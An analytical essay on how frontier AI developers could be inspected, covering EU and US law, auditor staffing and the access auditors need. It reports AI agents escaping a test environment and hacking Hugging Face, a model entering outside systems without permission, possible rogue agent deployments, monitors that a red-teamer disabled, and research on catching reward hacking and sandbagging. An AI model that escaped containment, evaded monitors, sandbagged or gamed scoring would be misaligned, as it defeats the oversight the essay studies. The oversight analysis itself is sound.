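The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts duties on companies, including American ones, that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks their models pose. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Its enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026.

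*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to frontier models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, that would be €900 million. In Lancashire the usual fine was £1, and many factory owners could save money by breaking the law and paying it.

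The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026). Factory inspectors could never close a mill, and private boiler inspectors could not shut down a boiler they thought might explode.

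The AI Office has started with the mildest of its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in these dealings. He says officials had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions. The AI Office has also opened complaints and whistleblower tools, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

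The unit in charge of this work has 36 people. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, so the unit has roughly one person for each. In 1833 each factory official was responsible for about 333 mills. This comparison makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is, because a superintendent could read a mill's registers in a morning, while a model takes far longer to examine and its developer may soon replace it.

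The first hard case concerns two incidents during tests in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office could not have sent such requests a month or two earlier, and AISI cannot send them now.

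The companies could argue that the incidents fall outside the law. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that is on sale but not the experiment in which it broke into another company's computers. The Commission's case would presumably be stronger where the model was already on the market. The factory inspectors lost a similar dispute over relays in 1850, and Parliament had to pass a new Act.

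### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports on their models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these reports include details of any evaluations by outsiders. But the law does not require outside evaluations. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

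*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so the state should let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. It accepts that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate AI. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that few people understand both AI and the law.

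The "verify" part of "trust but verify" is currently much weaker than the "trust" part. California can read what a developer writes about itself and sue if it learns that this is false, but SB 53 does not provide for on-site inspections. Before 1844, factory superintendents could similarly read a mill's registers but not enter its workrooms.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. An early draft would have required a yearly outside audit, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The Act is due to take effect at the start of 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

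Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a frontier developer must publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, update it every year and undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. The law also has rules on what the auditor can see, how long the company keeps the results and what it must publish. The Coalition is enthusiastic about the law, which is understandable because it campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of this one.

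The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows the company's own framework. This has some merit, because there is no agreement yet on what a safe developer should do, and an audit can at least reveal that a company is neglecting its promises or lying about them. But a company that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Factory inspectors also held mill owners to their posted working hours, but Parliament had set the limits on those hours.

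The company also hires its own auditor, and so presumably pays it. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, as doctors had when families could choose who certified their children.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition says that two laws passed in 2026 work together. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would do the auditing. As the Coalition describes them, neither law requires developers to submit to an audit.

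SB 813 seems to have been cut back in the legislature, from a permanent commission to working groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, still lists the bill's subject as a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission". A permanent commission could have built up its own staff and experience. Working groups normally produce a document and then disband, and their members may include people from the companies concerned.

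Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, passed in 2026, directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs, and legislators may have a bill to consider early in 2027. A Massachusetts bill would be stricter than any of the laws already passed, requiring an annual compliance audit and a risk evaluation about every four months. Evaluating that often makes sense when a developer can release several models between annual audits.

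### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills and passed few. The most relevant is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in early summer 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that the draft would adopt and considerably expand the Illinois requirement for independent audits.

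The draft also addresses whether federal law should override state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A single national audit would be simpler for developers than several different state audits, and it would cover companies that a state might struggle to reach. But if Congress overrode the Illinois law and then weakened its own audit requirement, the country could end up with less checking than it has now.

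Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different kind of bill on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. The proposal is closer to the British model of 1833 because a public body would be in charge.

Neither proposal is law. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

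### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, to give the staff responsible for them enough authority, to have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and to form a board committee to review the results.

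The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Inspecting models is hard. Mill owners also said they could not run their factories with officials walking about, but they kept them running under those conditions after 1844.

Trump put a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force in charge of the accord, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is not clear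 what the force could do to a company that did not report an incident.

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an external auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
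| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies have promised only that they "will aim" to meet the dates, and that they will deal with the task force through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

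The accord also largely lets the companies set the standard they are audited against. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A system could therefore pass even if its designers had intended something reckless.

The most likely benefit of voluntary audits is that auditors will gain experience inside companies before any federal law requires audits. According to the accord, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The danger is that voluntary audits will give politicians a respectable reason to put off a law, as private boiler inspection did in Britain.

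### Private and non-profit auditors

Illinois and the White House both rely on auditors, most of whom do not yet belong to an established profession. METR, a non-profit research group in California, is one of the best-known outside evaluators. It measures what AI agents can do on their own, partly by testing how long a task they can complete, and has examined models with their developers' agreement. METR has said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits.

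The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another non-profit, studies how audits of frontier developers should work but does not plan to carry them out itself. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Commercial firms are also interested in such audits, including Schellman, which already assesses companies' cybersecurity.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for such auditors. Publishing more information cannot settle whether a developer's safeguards work, because some details should stay secret and others mean little to non-experts. In other industries, independent auditors read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. French factory inspectors worked on a similar basis after 1892, under an oath not to reveal the manufacturing secrets they learned.

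It is less certain that auditors can do this for AI yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that designing evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know is "notoriously difficult". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* finds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Qualified people are also scarce, and AI auditors have no equivalent of the accountant's long-settled idea of what correct books look like.

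Other critics doubt that auditors will be independent enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the White House accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still fair, and there is little sign of an answer outside California's new register.

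### Which bodies can compel anything

| Body or measure | Position in December 2026 | Who does the checking | What a developer must do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Powers in force since August | Its own unit of 36 | Supply documents and model access, or risk fines and a recall | EU public funds |
| UK AISI | Operating | Its own staff | Nothing | UK government |
| US CAISI | Operating | Its own staff | Nothing | US government |
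| California SB 53 | In force | State officials, from companies' reports | Publish a framework and report incidents, or risk fines | State government |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect in 2027 | State officials, from companies' reports | Much the same as in California | State government |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July | Private auditors | Have an audit every year | Presumably the developer |
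| White House accord | First deadline 31 December | Auditors the company hires | Nothing legally binding | The developer |
| Federal bills | Not passed | Licensed auditors or a new board | Nothing yet | Not settled |

Only the EU AI Office can use its own staff to examine a frontier model against the developer's wishes, and developers may still dispute how far that power extends to testing. Illinois can compel a developer to be audited, but a private firm does the audit. California can compel a developer to publish and report, and New York soon will be able to. AISI, CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force cannot compel a developer to do anything.

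## How could an AI inspectorate recruit and keep enough skilled people?

An inspectorate could probably examine the five leading frontier AI developers with 25 to 40 people. Finding them would be hard, because few people have the skills and AI companies want to hire most of those who do. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are too few skilled people to run a system as strict as the one Massachusetts is considering. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

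Lawmakers have begun to require audits anyway. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. California plans to certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors. Government audits would help in the early years, but the government would be recruiting from the same small group of people.

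### Pay

The non-profit evaluator METR had 35 staff in August 2026, and its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted a team many times larger. Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, said that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of people held it back. Her remarks come from a Business Insider report summarised in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

METR already pays very well. In August, it advertised a job running evaluations, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Its advertisement for *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers $328,000 to $579,000. In March, it advertised *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers.

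METR's *Careers* page describes these base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. But AI companies can also give their staff shares, which non-profits and governments can't. Governments would struggle to match even the salaries. The main pay scale for US federal employees stops at a little under $200,000, though some agencies can pay specialists more.

An inspectorate would therefore need its own pay scale, but higher pay would not create more evaluators in the short run. If METR cannot fill its posts at $500,000, a government that offered the same would be hiring some of its staff from METR. The number of qualified people will grow only if somebody trains more.

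### Which skills can be taught

AI auditing is too new for reliable figures on how long training takes, so the times in this table are rough estimates. They are for recruits who already work in a related field.

| Skill | What an inspector uses it for | Likely recruits | Time to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Building tests, running models on them, finding faults in the results | Software and machine-learning engineers | 6 to 12 months |
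| Security | Testing a developer's defences, protecting its secrets, containing dangerous models | Professional security testers | 3 to 6 months |
| Reading training and incident records | Working out what a model did, and what staff knew | Researchers, accident investigators | 3 to 6 months |
| Law | Knowing what the developer must do and what counts as evidence | Lawyers, officials from other regulators | A few weeks for the main rules |
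| Interviewing | Getting honest answers from staff | Detectives, fraud examiners | A few weeks, then practice |

METR's advertisement for evaluation staff suggests that the shortage is worst among strong software engineers who work fast and are careful enough to spot errors in long transcripts of a model's work. METR requires these skills, but lists research judgement, clear writing and project management as only "nice to have". Few engineers can do all of this, and those who can have many other offers.

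Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, sets a higher standard. He told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. This seems right for judging whether a model is dangerous, but too strict for a compliance audit. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a promised test without knowing how to train a model. Accountants and security assessors could learn much of the compliance work within months, which would free the scarce specialists for risk evaluations.

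The quickest way to train evaluators is probably to put one or two recruits on each evaluation team. France did something similar after 1892, when new factory inspectors served a year on probation. To choose recruits, an inspectorate could follow METR, which often ends its interviews with a paid trial of about two days. Candidates could be given a real transcript and asked to find what went wrong. This would reveal more than a degree would and give a chance to people who had never worked at an AI company.

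### How many inspectors?

The following example uses assumed figures. Five developers each undergo three risk evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes eight people six weeks. Every developer also undergoes one compliance audit a year, which takes six people ten weeks. An inspector has 44 working weeks a year after holidays, illness and training.

The evaluations take 5 × 3 × 8 × 6 = 720 person-weeks and the audits take 5 × 6 × 10 = 300, for a total of 1,020. That is the work of about 23 full-time staff, of whom roughly 16 would run evaluations and 7 would do compliance audits.

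Some of these inputs have a basis in current practice. Six companies signed the White House accord, or five without the chip-maker Nvidia. The rate of three evaluations a year matches the interval in the Massachusetts bill. The closest comparison for team size is the six METR employees to whom Anthropic gave access in October 2026. The length of an evaluation is the weakest assumption. In its advertisement, METR mentions three months spent on a risk assessment of the whole industry, but not how many people worked on it.

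| Change to the example | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,020 | 23 |
| Two evaluations a year instead of three | 780 | 18 |
| Each evaluation takes twelve weeks | 1,740 | 40 |
| Six people work inside each developer all year, replacing the evaluations | 1,620 | 37 |
| Ten developers | 2,040 | 46 |
| Thirty developers | 6,120 | 139 |

The EU's AI Office is in roughly the position shown in the last row. Its 36-person unit could not examine every company this thoroughly, so it would have to choose the most important ones.

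Investigating incidents might add little to an inspectorate's staffing needs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the behavior of OpenAI's agents after they hacked Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Ten such investigations a year would take 36 person-weeks on site, less than one full-time job. But this leaves out the time spent on analysis elsewhere, and METR calls the investigation brief.

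Staff turnover would increase the number of people needed. If a quarter of the inspectors left each year and each replacement needed half a year to become useful, the inspectorate would need about 27 people to do the work of 23. The example also assumes that work arrives evenly. Sixteen evaluators make two teams, so if three developers released important models in the same month, one would have to wait. These figures exclude managers and the engineers who maintain the testing software.

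Even so, the main problem would be a shortage of skilled people, not money. Forty people at the top of METR's pay range for evaluators would cost about $20 million a year in salaries, well within the budget of a body like the UK's AI Security Institute. But METR itself employs fewer than 40 people. If Illinois, Massachusetts, the EU and the White House each wanted its own examination of the same five developers, they could need four such teams. Governments could need fewer evaluators if they accepted one another's evaluations, at least where their laws require the same things to be evaluated.

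### What AI tools can do for auditors

AI tools already let small teams read far more. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. The team of three could not read all this, so they gave most of the reading to AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at about $400,000 in computing credits, roughly a year's pay for one METR evaluator.

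METR warned that its AI helpers were often unreliable and might have made mistakes that nobody caught. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often sided uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also had no protection against helpers that deliberately misled it, which is a serious gap when a model from the company under investigation reads some of the transcripts.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already checked for misbehaviour. When set to raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of the innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

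These are good results, but they would be less useful when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of an inspectorate's 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An AI auditor with these error rates would find 80 of them and miss 20. It would also flag 4,995 of the other 99,900 transcripts, so only about one alarm in 63 would be real. If a person needed twenty minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, or almost a year's work for one inspector.

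Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not yet good enough when inspectors must catch almost every case. Their test may also be easier than real work. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from its recorded reasoning. In one case of reward hacking that every AI auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had written out its plan to fool the scorer, and a model that did not write out its plan would be harder to catch.

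Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to mark the transcripts. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have solved this. Still, an inspectorate should not depend on one developer's models, because an update could stop its tools from working. For the next few years, it should probably plan on AI helping its staff examine more material, not on employing fewer people.

### What the factory record suggests about keeping staff

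Factory inspectors who paid their own expenses had a reason to accept mill owners' hospitality. AI evaluators now accept computing power and office space from AI developers. OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate it, as Stan reports, and METR had to ask several times for higher usage limits. Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace for the METR team in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some of this is unavoidable, because confidential material may have to stay on the company's machines. But an inspectorate could pay for these resources from its own budget, and the law could require the developer to provide enough capacity.

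Factory deputies eventually got pensions, but a distant pension would probably not keep an engineer from leaving if an AI company offered twice the salary. A bonus that grew each year, and that an inspector would lose for misconduct, might work better.

Promotion to more responsible work could matter as much as pay. Horner let his deputies make few important decisions, and an able engineer would not stay long in such a job. Experienced evaluators should lead evaluations and put their names to the results, as METR's investigators did in the Hugging Face case. People who care about research may value this responsibility and credit more than a moderate raise.

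The staff should also come from different backgrounds. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same people on the staff and boards of several evaluators. He adds that many of these groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long supported work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for such ties.

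Inspectors who fear an AI catastrophe have no obvious reason to go easy on AI companies. But inspectors who share friends, funders and assumptions may miss the same things, and a company that dislikes their findings can call them partisan. In Ontario, a former manufacturer and a former union activist enforced the same factory law very differently. A team that included both an AI safety researcher and a fraud examiner with no links to the field would be more likely to notice what it was missing.

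### Hiring from the companies

An inspectorate could hardly avoid hiring people from AI companies, because much of the experience is there. Barnes herself came from OpenAI. The Factory Office's 1856 objection to recruits who knew the trade was based on little evidence. A former employee knows which records exist and which excuses are implausible. The greater danger is an inspector's remaining ties to the company, such as shares, friends there or the hope of a job.

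Evaluators have begun to write rules about their ties to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a longer standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. AEF-1 covers whether any evaluator works for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether an evaluator left such a job last month or will start one next month.

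The gap has already mattered in practice. While METR was preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The AEF-1 checklist still accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR does not seem to have hidden it. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR also contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. These examples show ties but do not prove that anybody softened a finding. Stuart's leniency towards mill owners raises the same difficulty.

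A public inspectorate could close most of these gaps with a few rules.

Inspectors and members of their households should not own shares in any frontier developer. The rule has to cover rivals of the company being inspected, because a harsh report on one company could raise the value of another. Recruits who cannot yet sell their shares could build testing tools or train colleagues until they can. Evaluation firms need a similar rule about their investors. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but would not stop OpenAI from using Goodfire as an assessor.

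An inspectorate could adapt scientific journals' conflict-of-interest rules to cover inspectors' past jobs. Bak-Coleman notes that *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Inspectors could disclose four years of past work and be barred from inspecting their former employer for the first two years. A four-year ban would be safer, but with only five developers it would waste much of what the recruits know.

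Secondments are riskier, because someone on loan from a developer expects to go back. They could teach inspectors how models are trained, but should not inspect their own company or see a competitor's secrets.

The rule on later jobs is the hardest to get right. Inspectors should report any job approach from a developer at once and stop working on that developer's case. They could also agree to wait a year after leaving before joining any developer they had recently examined. A year is a long time in AI, and an unpaid ban would put off many good candidates, so the inspectorate should pay former inspectors during the ban. If three leavers a year each received $400,000, the cost would be $1.2 million, a reasonable price for removing the temptation to write a favorable report about a future employer.

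### A few developers instead of thousands of mills

The factory comparison is weakest on how much contact inspectors have with the people they inspect. Factory inspectors visited most mills only briefly, once or twice a year. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that AI evaluators need continuing access like an employee's, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but the Hugging Face incident, which happened during development, supports its argument.

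Auditors who spend a long time with a company's staff are more likely to become friends with them. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks, until the staff become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw.

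Horner regularly dined with mill owners and prosecuted them anyway, so friendship does not always lead to capture. But an inspectorate cannot count on hiring people like Horner, and one failure would do more damage now. In 1833 each of the twelve factory officials covered about a twelfth of the country's mills. A team that examined one of five AI developers would cover a fifth of the industry, and a private evaluator may cover more. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). One of them, METR, also works with Anthropic.

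The small number of developers also makes it easier to check the inspectors. Nobody in 1833 could have sent a second official to every mill. An AI inspectorate could have a different team repeat one evaluation at each developer every year. In the staffing example, this would take 240 person-weeks, or between five and six more staff. If the second team found a serious problem that the first had missed, the inspectorate would have to find out why.

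Rotating inspectors between companies would help too, but moving a whole team at once would lose its knowledge of the company. Replacing two of a team's six inspectors each year would limit each inspector to three years with one company and always leave four who knew it well. The inspectorate should also give its staff their own office, away from the companies' employees.

Developers should not choose their own evaluators either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This would weaken auditors' incentive to please a particular developer. But until more people have trained for the work, the clearinghouse would often have to send the same few auditors back to the same companies.

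## What would AI inspectors need to see, and how could they get it?

AI inspectors would need to examine a developer's unreleased models, training logs, incident logs and internal documents, and to question its staff in private. METR had some of this access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026, but only with the companies' consent. In its most detailed investigations, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep evidence out of the published reports.

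### Six kinds of access

| Access | A question it can help answer | What an inspector still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help from it? | What stronger models the company runs internally |
| Unreleased models | What can the company's best models do? | Why they behave as they do |
| Reasoning records and internal workings | Did a model know it was breaking a rule? | How often this happens in real work |
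| Training and incident logs | How often do models misbehave, and did training reward it? | What managers knew |
| Internal documents | What did the company know, promise and decide? | Whether staff followed the documents |
| Staff interviews | What happens in practice, and which records are missing? | Whether staff felt free to talk |

According to Fortune (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. But the models a company uses internally may be much stronger than its public ones. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model.

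A reasoning record is the text a model produces while working through a task, before it acts. The internal workings are the numerical activity inside the model. They may contain information missing from the reasoning record, but researchers can interpret only part of them.

Documents and interviews give an inspector more information about the company than about any one model. AVERI, the institute that studies how to audit AI developers, wants auditors to examine the whole company, and its director discusses this proposal in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026). Examining the whole company makes sense because a model that behaves well in tests can still do harm if the company monitors it badly or lets someone steal it.

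### AVERI's assurance levels

"Audited" could mean that somebody tested a public model for a week or that a team spent a year inside the company. AVERI's January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings.

At AAL-1, auditors examine an AI system for a limited time. The technology news site The Decoder roughly equates this with current practice, in which outsiders do some testing with restricted access to models. At AAL-4, which AVERI calls "treaty-grade", auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

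The scale would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief test as a thorough audit. But the levels grade the audit and not the company's safety, so a developer could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit that had gone badly.

### What four companies showed METR

In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the four companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI agents internally, and that companies privately reported incidents to it. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, says that METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four.

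METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. Nobody could have established that by testing public models, because it depends on how each company monitors its agents.

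One METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, which also found new weaknesses.

METR has criticised a company that gave it access. In March, METR (2026) compared the unredacted and public versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording.

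### Closer access in October and November 2026

The METR team in Anthropic's offices has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of posting resident examiners inside the largest banks.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the publication terms. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but may not reveal the redacted material.

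Anthropic had broader rights over METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew what kind of evidence was missing, but they had to rely on METR's account of much of what it showed.

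OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fall short of this, because each assessor gets only the access it needs for a particular evaluation. METR, for example, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will get the run's monitoring logs, saved versions of the model and records of the model's attempts at tasks.

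Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

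This last rule stops an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also gives the company considerable control over what the assessor can publish from interviews. Under the same rule, the inspector who heard from mill boys in 1836 about their thirty-four-hour shift could not have published their story until their employers confirmed it or he found other proof.

### What METR asked for after the Hugging Face incident

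In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR wanted the investigations to establish what the agents did and what in their training had caused it. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

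OpenAI invited METR in within days, at first for two days. The visit grew into the six-day investigation whose report METR published in August.

| What METR had asked for | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 285 at first, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in; about 1,300 by the third visit |
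| To interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training |

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. METR could not search the company's systems itself and had to ask for each set of data. To OpenAI's credit, it supplied the larger set after METR pointed out that the first was incomplete. But METR still had only OpenAI's assurance that nobody had edited the transcripts, so the investigation fell far short of AAL-4.

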